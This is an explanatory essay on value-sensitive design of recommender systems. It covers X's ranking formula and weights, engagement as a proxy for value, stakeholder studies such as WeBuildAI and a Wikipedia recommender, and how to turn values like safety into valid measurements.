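# Value-sensitive design of recommender systems: usefulness, well-being, rights, public discourse and safety

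## What a recommender system optimises, and what value-sensitive design asks of it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, usually without a search query. Recommender systems choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs in a streaming mix, the stories in a news app and the products on a shop's front page. Unlike a search engine, a recommender has to offer something useful to a person who has not asked for it. News apps need recommenders because people cannot search for an event they have not heard about.

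Most recommender systems rank items by predicting which ones a person will click, watch, like or share. Value-sensitive design is a method from the 1990s for designing technology to reflect the values of everyone it affects. To apply it to a recommender, the operator states what the system should achieve for its users, for the people who make the content and for people who never open the app, then checks whether the ranking achieves it.

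### From a pool of posts to one person's feed

The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because the company publishes much of the code behind it. Posts pass through four stages before reaching a reader: moderation, candidate selection, ranking and re-ranking. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, presents this sequence as a simplified picture of many commercial systems, and X's feed fits it fairly well.

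In moderation, the operator removes items that break its rules, and the later stages work with what remains. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, the code that X released in August 2026 includes its filters for problematic content. Users can now also check whether any restriction applies to their own posts, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. How much moderation is needed depends on where the items come from. A newspaper's recommender draws on stories written by its own staff and a music service on what publishers supply, but a social network has to handle anything its users post without prior review.

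Candidate selection quickly narrows a pool of possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the visitor, because scoring every post on a large platform for every visitor would take too much computation. In the notes that accompany its code, X (2026) describes two sources of candidates: posts from accounts the person follows, and posts that machine learning retrieves from the rest of the platform. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, codepointer's walk through the January 2026 release, traces how the code then adds data to each candidate, such as engagement statistics and facts about the author, and filters the pool again. This later filtering can depend on the reader, since a post from an account that one person has blocked may be acceptable to someone else.

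Ranking is the core of personalisation. X uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok. For each candidate the model estimates how likely this person is to respond in each of several ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action *a*) × P(this person does *a* on seeing this post)

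The actions include liking, replying, sharing and tapping "not interested", and unwelcome reactions have negative weights. In early December 2026, Peter Mick, a user who reads every release of the code, put a like at 0.708 points, a share (including copying a post's link) at 20 and "not interested" at −55.72 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. As an invented example, suppose the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a share and a 0.2% chance of "not interested". On these three terms alone, the post scores 0.071 + 0.200 − 0.111, or about 0.16. If the chance of "not interested" rises to 0.6%, the score falls to about −0.06. A rare reaction can thus outweigh a common one purely because of the weights.

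The weights also change. After the August release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that copying a link counted 40 times as much as a like; on Mick's December figures the ratio is about 28. Over the same months, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. Outside readings of such code deserve some caution. When Twitter published an earlier version in 2023, several accounts said they had found the ranking weights, but *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a New York University research centre, pointed out that those numbers were used only to retrieve candidates.

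The ranking stage scores each post by itself, so ten posts on the same story can all score well and fill the screen. A re-ranking step then compares the items with one another and spreads them out by topic, author or source. Antipov noted that X's code contains measures against a monotonous feed. Operators also add signals unrelated to predicted reactions. Stray and colleagues mention the credibility of a source, the variety of a playlist and whether a post tends to inspire people.

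### Engagement as a proxy

The reactions in that sum are all forms of engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behaviour that occurs in the normal course of using a platform and that somebody thinks correlates with value to the user, the platform or another stakeholder (anyone the system affects). Under this definition, engagement depends on judgement, because someone at the company has to decide that a click or a share is a sign of something good. The definition also excludes anything people would reveal only if asked.

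Operators rely on engagement chiefly because behavioural signals outnumber survey answers and human ratings by many orders of magnitude. A platform can survey only a small fraction of its users, and paid raters are expensive, but every session produces clicks and pauses from which a model can learn. Money also plays a part, though less directly than one might expect. Subscription services depend on people staying for months, a goal that current designs serve badly. Many advertising-funded services use one recommender to choose content and another, with a different objective, to choose ads. Direct optimisation for profit is most advanced in online shopping.

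People's behaviour usually correlates with what they value but does not fully capture it. People act out of habit, on poor information or because nothing better is available. If someone watches ten short videos at one in the morning and regrets it, the system still records ten signals of interest. The same signal can also mean different things. The time a reader spends on an article varies with whether it was the first they clicked in a list. If older people read more slowly, a measure based on reading time will overstate how satisfied they are.

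That last difficulty applies to X's plans. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Reading may well be better evidence of interest than a like, which takes only a tap, but it is still behaviour, and somebody still has to decide how much weight to give it.

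Signals also become less reliable once authors know that they affect ranking. If predicted replies raise a post's score, authors have a reason to write posts designed to attract replies. X now labels posts that appear to push people to reply, share or click, and says that a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is live but could not confirm it, because the final switch is not in the public code. If it is live, X has decided that a reply someone solicited this way is worth less than a reply in a conversation, a distinction that a count of replies does not capture.

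Most recommenders in use predict a person's immediate response to the next set of items. That response gives little indication of whether the person will be better informed, healthier or less lonely a year later, and much of any such change will not be visible on the platform.

### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn laid the groundwork for value-sensitive design in a 1992 paper on human agency and responsible computer system design, which ended by calling for empirical work alongside the philosophy. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) described a full method in which designers repeat and combine conceptual, empirical and technical investigations throughout a project. One of its case studies concerned informed consent in web browsers' use of cookies, the small files with which websites recognise returning visitors.

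The literature on value-sensitive design defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Some critics think this definition, which covers both justice and entertainment, is too broad. Value-sensitive design also separates direct stakeholders, who use the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. Analysing both groups is the first of the fourteen methods surveyed by Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017). A recommender's direct stakeholders are its viewers, creators and operator. Its indirect stakeholders are easier to miss. If a travel app sends crowds to a little-known village, the villagers are stakeholders even if none of them has the app. If a shopping site steers millions of people towards a polluting product, the people who live with the pollution are stakeholders too.

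In a conceptual investigation, designers identify the stakeholders, define what each value means in this setting and find where values conflict. For example, the operator of a news app may want more diversity. Diversity might serve readers' freedom to choose, participation in civic life, tolerance between groups or a challenge to the status quo, and these aims lead to different feeds. A feed of sport, cooking and politics covers varied topics but may never show the reader an opposing opinion. The operator has to decide which kind of diversity it wants before anyone can measure it or design for it.

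Empirical investigations study the people concerned through interviews, surveys, workshops or observation. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) describes one for a digital archive. Archivists, platform owners, researchers and publishers discussed what they wanted from recommendations, and the research team used the discussion to propose measures. One was the quality of the path that a recommendation opens for a researcher, and another was whether an item appears in a suitable context. An engineer starting from click data would probably not have thought of either. However, the sample included few non-expert users, and the team had not yet tested whether its measures track what stakeholders find satisfying.

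*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) observes that the people who design recommenders typically work for the platform's owner, and that the field has few examples of bringing other people's values into the design process. It proposes that designers work with the people the system will affect.

In the technical investigation, designers study how an existing system helps or hinders a value, or build one that supports it. Reading X's published weights is a small example of the first. Designing for diversity is an example of the second. Diversity is a property of a list, not of an item, so a system that scores each article separately cannot represent it, however carefully the operator defined the term. Designers need to score whole lists, which is more complicated and takes more computation, or add a re-ranking step. They may then return to the conceptual question of whether the kind of diversity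 they can feasibly compute is the kind they wanted.

### A list of values for recommenders

The broadest attempt to apply this way of thinking to recommenders is a synthesis by Stray and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2022 and in revised form in a journal in June 2024. Of the journal version's 22 authors, nine worked at universities, eight at Meta, Google, Spotify and Adobe, two at the BBC and three at civil society organisations. They wanted the paper to be useful to people who build large systems, so they documented what companies already do rather than trying to derive an ideal process from first principles.

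For their preprint, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) began with four existing compilations: a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, a large user research project at the BBC, a collection of well-being measures relevant to AI, and a process for ethical system design from the engineering association IEEE. They then turned to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose roughly 100 members include companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. About 40 people responded to an open invitation. A survey asked them to pick a type of recommender, such as a news aggregator, and rate how much each value on the draft list mattered for it. They then discussed the values in small groups at a workshop.

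Fourteen of the 29 participants who described themselves beforehand came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all were US-based. The authors had expected this, and to offset it they added a set of global "techno-moral virtues", the feminist ethic of care, and African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds among people. They combined these with the workshop transcripts and the literature participants recommended, then merged and edited the entries over several rounds.

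The result is a table of 32 values, most of which fall under five themes. An appendix gives an interpretation, a possible indicator and a possible design for each value except entertainment.

*Usefulness* is how much the system benefits users, creators and the operator. It includes people's control over what the recommender shows them, and agency, meaning help with the rest of their lives, such as finding a course or a job.

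*Well-being* concerns how well people's lives go, partly by objective measures and partly by their own feelings and judgements. It is the largest theme and covers mental and physical health, connection, belonging, self-expression, personal growth and entertainment.

*Legal and human rights* are values that amount to obligations towards somebody. Privacy, freedom of expression, fairness, accessibility, transparency and accountability belong here.

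*Public discourse* is about what a society knows and how its members argue. It takes in accuracy, diversity, informativeness, civic engagement and tolerance.

*Safety* means that nobody should face bullying, attack, dehumanising treatment or disturbing content because of the system, and that recommendations should not promote violence.

The journal version adds a sixth heading, societal values, which covers progress, labour, tradition, environmental sustainability and duty. Participants did not treat these as especially relevant to online platforms, though according to the paper their importance varies a great deal between cultures.

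The appendix gives an idea of how far each theme is from something an engineer could use:

| Theme | Example value | Possible indicator | Possible design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Usefulness | Long-term retention; satisfaction surveys | Show people more of what they rate highly |
| Well-being | Well-being | Questionnaires on satisfaction with life | Limits on screen time |
| Legal and human rights | Privacy | A data protection impact assessment | Controls that limit the use of personal data |
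| Public discourse | Diversity | Measures of variety within a feed | Algorithms that vary topics and sources |
| Safety | Safety, security | Whether people feel that most others can be trusted | Moderation of hate speech; parental controls |

The entries differ in how easily a recommender system can measure or influence them. A system can compute the variety within a feed for every list it produces. General trust in other people is an outcome for a whole society, and a team that removed every abusive post from its feed might never see that trust change. The authors knew of no design for progress.

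### Why values and not only harms

Stray and colleagues think in the preprint that harms alone are too narrow a frame for recommenders. Much public argument is about harm, and it might seem more urgent to stop a feed from making people depressed than to make it more inspiring. They grant that the difference between preventing harms and promoting values is sometimes only one of wording, since a harm can often be described as a failure to respect a value. But under the standard principles of medical ethics, doctors should do good as well as avoid harm, and they see no reason to expect less of a recommender.

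Their stronger argument starts from the fact that a recommender has to optimise something. A rule against promoting falsehoods excludes some articles from a news recommender, but doesn't determine which of the thousands of true ones to put first. People also often demand that social media stop optimising for engagement, but the ranking score would still have to be based on something. In terms of the pipeline, an operator can use a list of harms to filter out posts and set some negative weights, but not to put the remaining posts in order.

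An operator could reply that engagement minus harms is a good objective, and X's formula, with its large penalty for "not interested", looks much like this. The argument does not rule this out, but it implies that such an operator still has a definition of good, namely engagement, and has to defend it against the problems described above. The argument also does not establish that the definition should come from a list of 32 values, or who should write it.

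Regulation has mostly focused on harms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks of their systems every year, including risks to fundamental rights, minors and elections, and to mitigate what they find. In the journal version, Stray and colleagues call this narrow because it deals only with potential harms and because the mitigation generally happens after the company has built the system. Value-sensitive design would start earlier. But it is easier for a regulator to forbid a specific harm than to require a company to be good for people, and they concede that even with a useful measure, nobody has settled what level of it would be acceptable.

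### What the synthesis leaves open

The authors do not claim that their list of values is complete or universal, and they do not rank the values. They focus on social media, news and entertainment, and think it is too early for a general theory of value-sensitive design for recommenders. Companies publish little about how they build values into their products, so the account of industrial practice relies heavily on what the authors saw at their own workplaces, including some of the companies described. This makes the account better informed than most outside descriptions, but also harder to check.

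Evidence about effects is also limited. For most of the values, researchers cannot yet separate what a recommender does to people from what those people would have sought out anyway. For example, observational data have not settled whether using social media makes people depressed or depressed people use it more. Some researchers suspect that experiments inside the platforms may be the only reliable way to find out, which would require the companies' cooperation.

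The largest gap is in how to choose which values to promote. The journal version sets out seven steps a company can follow to build a value into its product, but the steps begin after somebody has chosen the value. It offers no procedure for making that choice or for giving users, creators and outsiders a part in it, and it lists this among the field's major open problems.

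## Finding out who is affected and what they value

An operator cannot tell from a list of 32 values which ones matter to the people its recommender affects. To find out, its designers identify those people, ask them what they value, and record where their answers conflict. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later. If the designers miss a group, they won't hear from its members, and a poorly chosen method can produce answers that reflect the questions more than what people value.

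### Listing the stakeholders

Following the content from its source to its eventual use helps to identify less obvious stakeholders, whom the division into direct and indirect stakeholders does not always bring to mind. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* does this for Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. Archivists, curators and librarians are upstream. Providers aggregate and digitise the material, system stakeholders own and run the platform, and consumers are researchers, teachers and students. Publishers, educational platforms and the media are downstream. The upstream and downstream groups are mostly indirect stakeholders.

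For a food delivery app, the same exercise would identify restaurants, couriers, the platform's staff and customers. It might then add restaurants not on the app and residents of the streets where couriers wait. *Recommending With, Not For* also includes the people an item is about, such as a community in a news story, who are easy to miss. It suggests asking the first participants who else should take part. Designers usually draft the list, and they have trouble noticing groups they have overlooked.

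No project can consult everybody on a long list. Designers may have to rely on earlier research about one group or let someone speak for another, but they should write down that they did so.

### Choosing how to ask

The common methods differ in what they cost and in what they can find out:

| Method | Cost | Depth | Representativeness | Influence on the final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Low per person | Shallow; people answer only what the designers thought to ask | High if the sample is random and enough people reply | Usually low; designers interpret the results |
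| Interviews | Moderate; transcripts take time to analyse | High; people can explain their reasons | Low; usually a few dozen people | Usually low; designers interpret the results |
| Focus groups | Moderate; one session covers several people | Fairly high; participants respond to one another, but confident speakers can dominate | Low | Low to moderate |
| Co-design | High; often months of repeated sessions | High; participants work on actual design choices | Low; favours people with time to spare | High if designers share decisions |
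| Deliberative panel | High; members need recruiting, briefing and moderators | High, but on few questions | High if organisers draw members by lot to mirror the population | Depends on what the operator has promised |

A team can combine them, for example by using interviews to discover which questions a survey should contain.

The last column depends as much on the operator as on the method. *Recommending With, Not For* describes a spectrum of participation. In consultation, designers informally ask people for opinions. Involvement gives people more substantial chances to contribute to decisions, and participation lets them guide the process and even set its agenda. In co-production, they have an equal say over a project's goals and outcomes. Much recent co-design of AI systems has consisted of a single workshop or focus group about something the designers had already made, which is involvement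 at most.

Deliberative panels are still rare in this field. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) counts Meta's Community Forums among the first steps towards democratic decisions about AI. But a panel may do harm if its advice has no effect. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns of "participation fatigue" when organisers consult people repeatedly without tangible results.

Designers also have to decide how broad a question to ask. The BBC's research on audience values, to which Lianne Kerlin contributed, began with what people want from their lives, such as belonging to a group or having autonomy, before turning to media. Answers to such broad questions apply to many products but are hard to turn into a ranking score. A question about one feed is easier to act on but less likely to bring up anything the feed does not already offer.

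Whatever method designers use, averaging the answers will hide disagreements they need to know about. A useful record shows which groups disagree and about what: whether a value matters, what it means, or whether the present system respects it.

### Customers and engineers on a Chinese platform

In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) compared the people who build a recommender with the people who use it. They studied a large Chinese online-to-offline platform, the kind of app people use to find and order meals, travel and other local services. They drew up a list of values from earlier research, and two focus groups of six or seven people revised it. In April and May 2021 they interviewed 20 users and 10 of the platform's engineers, product managers and software architects, for 30 to 75 minutes each. They ended up with five values: recommendation quality, privacy,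 transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. Users and practitioners mostly agreed that these mattered but differed over what it would take to respect them.

Practitioners judged quality by checking whether a model ranked items a person had liked above items they had not, then looked at clicks and purchases. Users judged it by other things, such as how long it took to find something good. Several cared little about the exact order, and some distrusted the top positions. One user said that seeing a certain food would put them off eating anything, but in an average over all recommendations that food would be an ordinary miss. Practitioners also put accuracy ahead of diversity and novelty, partly because they had no good measure of novelty. Some users put diversity and novelty first because they already knew their favourites and wanted to find something else.

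Fairness meant different things to the two groups. Practitioners worried that a few popular merchants would take most of the exposure and drive the others off the platform, so they gave less popular ones extra chances. Users mainly wanted to know whether they were paying more than other people. Some suspected that platforms raise prices for loyal customers or iPhone owners. The practitioners' remedy could make users more suspicious, because they may mistake an unfamiliar shop for a paid promotion. One user said they suspected this every time.

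Practitioners protected privacy by obtaining consent and removing identifying details. These steps don't help users who dislike having an algorithm guess their income, or who suspect companies of passing data to one another. To improve transparency, the platform attached short explanations to its recommendations, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". Many users had not noticed them or found them uninformative. Most did not want to know how the system worked in general, but some wanted to know what data it used or why it had gone wrong. To build trust, practitioners checked merchants and removed fake reviews, but a few counterfeit brands or suspicious ratings could still make a user distrust the platform. Bad experiences on other platforms also reduced users' trust in this one.

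Chen and colleagues trace these gaps to differences in objectives, expectations and power. Engineers work with figures for the whole platform and have to improve them. Each user sees one feed, cannot compare it with anyone else's and has little control over the data behind it. Neither group is simply mistaken, so showing users the engineers' figures would not close the gaps.

The interviews show how such differences arise but not how common they are. All 20 users were between 20 and 40 years old, and 12 of them were students or worked in engineering or algorithm research. The researchers interviewed no merchants, although fairness between merchants was one of the topics.

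### A measure from a disagreement among archivists

The researchers held the focus groups for Monasterium.net in March 2025. They chose 25 experts from more than 70 candidates, five for each stakeholder group, and held one-hour discussions. To draw out differences, they used provocative statements, such as the claim that a researcher need not understand a recommendation as long as it is relevant.

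All the groups wanted relevant recommendations, and there was strong opposition to recommending items because they were popular. One downstream participant thought that a charter nobody had looked at for 150 years might be interesting for that very reason. A system stakeholder, however, thought popular items could help newcomers find their way around. Participants also disagreed about whether to represent all collections equally or give the finest items more visibility. One provider complained that the available material perpetuates the interests of scholars of the 19th and early 20th centuries.

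The researchers developed a measure called Collection Representation from this disagreement. It compares how recommendations are distributed across contributing archives, periods and document types with what the collection contains. The study gives no formula, but in a simple version, designers could divide an archive's share of recommendations by its share of the charters. An archive with 10% of the charters and 2% of the recommendations would score 0.2, and a score of 1 would mean exposure in proportion to its size.

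The focus groups identified something worth counting, but the platform still has to make the difficult choice of what to compare its recommendations against. Past priorities influenced which documents were digitised, so a recommender that matched the digital collection would reproduce those priorities. Comparing the recommendations with all surviving charters would avoid this, but would require an estimate of what remains undigitised. A third option is to give every archive equal exposure, whatever its size.

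### A recommender for Wikipedia's volunteers

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, took stakeholders' views as far as a working system. Their method has five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders and study their values, goals and motives.
2. Choose algorithmic approaches that reflect the findings, and build prototypes.
3. Work out how to recruit participants and deploy the prototypes in ways the community accepts.
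4. Deploy the system, collect feedback and refine it.
5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept the system, whether it is accurate and how it affects the community.

They applied the method to WikiProjects, groups of Wikipedia editors who work on a subject such as military history. Participation in these groups was declining, so the team built a recommender that suggested new members. The team identified three stakeholders: newcomers, project organisers and Wikipedia as a whole. It relied on existing research for newcomers and Wikipedia. For the organisers, it posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects took part.

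Organisers tended to prefer experienced editors, but Wikipedia also needs to keep its beginners. Organisers also did not want software to send invitations automatically. The team recorded these views in a grid, with a row for each design option, a column for each stakeholder and a plus or minus for each reason. It then dropped any option to which a group strongly objected, including automatic invitations. Value-sensitive designers call such an objection a value dam. The system ranked experienced editors and beginners separately so that the beginners would not be crowded out.

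Over six months, 16 organisers from 18 projects received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. After the first batch, organisers pointed out that some of the suggested editors had been blocked or warned for vandalism, so the team added a filter. The team also tried four ways of matching editors to projects. Organisers gave the highest ratings to the simplest, which counted an editor's recent changes to articles on the project's subject. They invited 47% of the people it suggested, compared with 16% to 28% for the others.

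Despite their stated preference, organisers invited experienced editors and beginners at almost the same rate, 34% and 32%. Experienced editors who received no message made 62% fewer edits to a project's articles in the following week than in the week before, while those an organiser invited made 19% fewer. Organisers chose whom to invite, so this gap may partly reflect their skill at picking committed editors. An invitation made no measurable difference for beginners. A team that checked only invitation rates would have concluded that the system served beginners just as well as experienced editors.

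This level of involvement takes time. The design, deployment and evaluation lasted nine months. Zhu and colleagues also found it hard to explain the algorithms well enough for organisers to suggest improvements. They temporarily withdrew two of the four matching methods because organisers found the reasoning behind them confusing.

### Letting stakeholders build the ranking function

In the Wikipedia project, the researchers translated people's views into an algorithm. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had stakeholders do more of the translation themselves. The team worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors such as shops to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.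 The new algorithm was meant to rank possible recipients by weighing need, driving distance and other factors.

The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple taking part together) and six donors. Each could help to build a personal ranking function, as follows:

1. **Choosing the factors.** The researchers went back to their earlier study of what stakeholders thought fair. They kept the considerations that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. The eight factors included travel time, the poverty rate, access to fresh food and the time since the last donation.
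2. **Comparing pairs.** In a one-hour session, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and said which one should get the donation. From the answers, software estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor.
3. **Writing a rule.** Participants who wanted to elaborate assigned points to the factors directly, tried the result on a few pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the learned version.
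4. **Choosing between the two.** Participants answered 50 new comparisons. The researchers then showed them graphs of both models under neutral names and went through the cases where the models disagreed. Each participant picked the model closer to their own thinking.
5. **Seeing the combined result.** For each donation, every participant's model ranks the recipients, and a voting rule merges the rankings. Participants tried the resulting tool, which shows a member of staff the top twelve organisations and how each stakeholder group ranked them.

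The learned model is a weighted sum:

score of a recipient = Σ (this person's weight on factor *f*) × (the recipient's value on *f*)

X's ranking score has the same general form, but there the company sets the weights.

Of the 15 people who completed every session, 10 chose the learned model. The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his written rule, even though the learned model matched 90% of his new answers and his rule matched 76%. He thought policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions. One staff member's written rule favoured poorer areas, while her comparisons reflected daily concerns such as travel time. She chose the learned model because she thought it was closer to practice. So the same person can appear to hold different values depending on how researchers ask, and there may be no neutral way to ask.

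*WeBuildAI* reports a simulation of the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 100 means that one organisation receives everything, inequality between recipients fell from 68 under the staff's own choices to 42 under the algorithm. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. The fairer distribution did not require longer trips, as the median fell slightly from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation allowed for opening hours and the types of food each recipient accepts, but could not show whether a volunteer would have taken each trip.

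Building the models also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared mostly about driving time. Some did, but others gave the recipients' needs equal weight. A staff member said the organisation probably heard mainly from volunteers who minded the driving.

The people who eat the food took no part, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The researchers explain that these clients usually do not know how the food reaches them and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Almost all the participants were white, and everyone who answered the optional questions about education had attended college. The researchers planned to recruit more widely in their next step.

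### Objections and replies

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected in 2009 that a designer who arrives with a list of values is likely to find the values on the list. They wanted designers to start from people's own experiences. The developers of value-sensitive design present their lists as prompts for thought, not complete inventories, but a prompt can still influence what people discuss. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this problem by following Borning and Muller's call to put listed values in context and by having their focus groups discuss what was missing or superfluous.

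Their study also shows a risk in relying on what people bring up. The researchers dropped controllability and autonomy during the interviews because participants paid little attention to them. Users may not ask for control over a feed if they have never had any. A list of values is useful here because it reminds the interviewer to raise the subject. It seems sensible to start with open questions and use the list afterwards.

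In 2011, Manders-Huits raised another objection, that value-sensitive design lacks an ethical theory for choosing among the values it uncovers. Designers may learn from interviews that customers value low prices and merchants value exposure, but not which value should prevail or whether a widely held value is a good one.

IEEE 7000, a design standard published in 2021, uses ethical theory to identify stakeholders' values. A project team describes how the system will operate and asks stakeholders about its likely benefits and harms (utilitarianism), its effects on people's character (virtue ethics) and the duties it involves (duty ethics). The team then ranks the resulting values, turns them into requirements and documents its decisions. This makes it harder to overlook a value or hide a choice. But the theories can conflict, and the standard leaves the final ranking to the organisation.

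Zhu and colleagues take the more modest position that designers can improve a system without knowing what a perfectly just one would look like. This is convincing when nearly everyone sees a change as an improvement, as with the filter for vandals. It helps the archive less, because giving neglected collections more exposure means giving celebrated ones less.

Critics also point out that designers keep most of the power. The users whom Chen and colleagues interviewed could describe problems but had no say in fixing them. Participants at 412 Food Rescue had far more influence, but they could weigh only the factors that the researchers had selected. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* extends this criticism to participation based on individual preferences in general. Its example is the assignment of students to schools, where a parent can rank schools but has no way to say that the city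 needs better ones.

*Recommending With, Not For* largely accepts the criticism. It proposes what it calls participatory recommendation, in which the people affected would help decide whether a recommender is needed at all, help design the measures of success and, in the fullest version, have an equal say in whether to release the system. In one of its cases, schoolteachers looking for non-fiction for their pupils said in interviews that search engines often led them to paywalled texts. They wanted a tool that found free texts at the right reading level. Teachers would help set the objectives of such a tool and judge whether it met them, as well as comment on its layout.

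Much of this is still a research programme. People without technical training would need new ways to judge a recommender, because some properties can't be seen in any single list of recommendations. For example, whether musicians get a fair share of exposure is visible only across many listeners. The proposal is to start with small systems, with the expectation that designs for global platforms will grow out of many local projects. The way most large recommenders make money is another obstacle. A company that earns more when people stay longer may not like what its co-designers propose, and it can release the system without their agreement unless it has given them a say in that decision.

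## Turning a value into a measurement

Even when a company and its stakeholders agree that safety matters, someone has to choose the number that will represent it in the ranking score. Engineers call this operationalising a value, which means stating it as something a system can measure and act on. The people who choose the number have considerable influence over the recommender, because the ranking depends on the number itself, not on what they meant it to represent.

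### From a value to a requirement

In 2013, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, a tool for this work. Values are at the top, norms in the middle state what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and design requirements at the bottom are specific enough to build to and check. One of his examples, which Delft Design for Values (2018) also mentions, is housing for chickens. Animal welfare is the value, enough living space is a norm, and a minimum floor area for each bird would be a requirement.

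*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) distinguishes conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which translates it into norms and requirements for one product. Designers can also start from an existing requirement and ask what it is for. For example, X heavily penalises posts that users are likely to mark "not interested". The penalty might be there to respect users' wishes or to stop them leaving, and these aims could justify different penalties.

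Suppose the operator of a social network starts with the value of safety and takes it to include protection from hate speech. This choice already leaves out bullying that has nothing to do with the victim's religion or race, as well as a stranger's persistent but polite messages to a teenager.

The norm might be that the feed should not recommend posts that attack people for belonging to a group. Somebody has to decide which groups count and whether a joke is an attack. Stray and colleagues point out that definitions of hate speech are constantly debated and that every choice has some undesirable side effects. Broadening a definition to protect more targets also catches more legitimate argument.

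The requirement might be that no more than five of every 10,000 post views are of posts that a classifier rates as at least 80% likely to be hate speech. An engineer can check this every day, but a post now counts as hateful only if the classifier flags it. The classifier may miss insults in code words, and it may flag posts by people who quote abuse they have received and condemn it. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) note in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that members of minority groups report that platforms have mistaken such posts for hate speech. The limit also applies to total views, regardless of who sees the posts, so a feed could meet it and still be unsafe for a small minority whose members account for all five views.

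At each level, designers can ask whether the new statement is an appropriate and sufficient response to the one above it. This requirement is appropriate but not sufficient, so the operator needs at least one other measurement, such as how often members of each group say they have seen abuse.

### Tests of a good measurement

Stray and colleagues take their tests from social science, where researchers often have to measure things they cannot observe directly. Three of them concern validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to:

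- *Content validity* means that it covers all the relevant parts of the value. A hate speech classifier that reads only text lacks it, because a harmless caption can become an insult when someone puts it over a picture of a skunk.
- *Convergent validity* means that it agrees with other accepted measurements. The classifier's results should rise and fall with the judgements of trained raters, for example.
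- *Discriminant validity* means that it captures something the other measurements do not. If the classifier responds mainly to swearing, it is measuring rudeness.

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers check whether repeating it gives the same answer, whether different judges agree, and whether different wordings of a survey question produce similar answers. A reliable measurement can still be invalid because, for example, a classifier may make the same mistake every time.

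A measurement should also be fair across groups. Suppose two people are equally satisfied with a 600-word article. One reads 300 words a minute and finishes in two minutes, while the other reads 200 and takes three. If the operator uses reading time to measure satisfaction, the slower reader looks 50% more satisfied. If older readers tend to be slower, the operator may conclude that the app serves them especially well and overlook their complaints. Comparing each person's reading time with their own average would remove the effect of speed. But it would also hide real differences in satisfaction between people, because someone who disliked everything in the app would look average.

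The last test is legitimacy, meaning that the people affected can accept both the measurement and how the operator arrived at it. Two measurements may predict the same outcome equally well but differ in legitimacy. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute. It includes an example from Facebook, which has asked users whether a post is "good for the world". Former employees have claimed that the company chose this question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. The report notes that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. Such a question may have excellent convergent validity, but users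 who answered it might object if they learned why the company had picked it.

Operators can gain legitimacy by publishing how they measure a value, submitting to outside audits, or letting users help choose the measurement, as 412 Food Rescue did with its ranking functions.

### Goodhart's law

Even a valid measurement can get worse once decisions depend on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, when a pupil's progress depends on test scores, teachers start teaching to the test, and the scores become a worse measure of what pupils know.

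YouTube's early rankings relied heavily on clicks. Viewers click before they have seen the video, so a creator can get clicks with a misleading title. In 2012 YouTube began to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first but more people kept coming back in the long run. Watch time was a better proxy, though creators can also inflate it, for example by padding their videos.

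In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement. The engagement was real, but it no longer showed that a page had anything of its own to offer the community it claimed to represent.

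A proxy can also fail without anyone trying to exploit it. If engagement and value are only loosely related, a system that picks the most engaging posts out of thousands will pick many that are engaging for some other reason, such as outrage. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 fits this explanation. Users called posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, good for the world less often than average and bad for the world more often.

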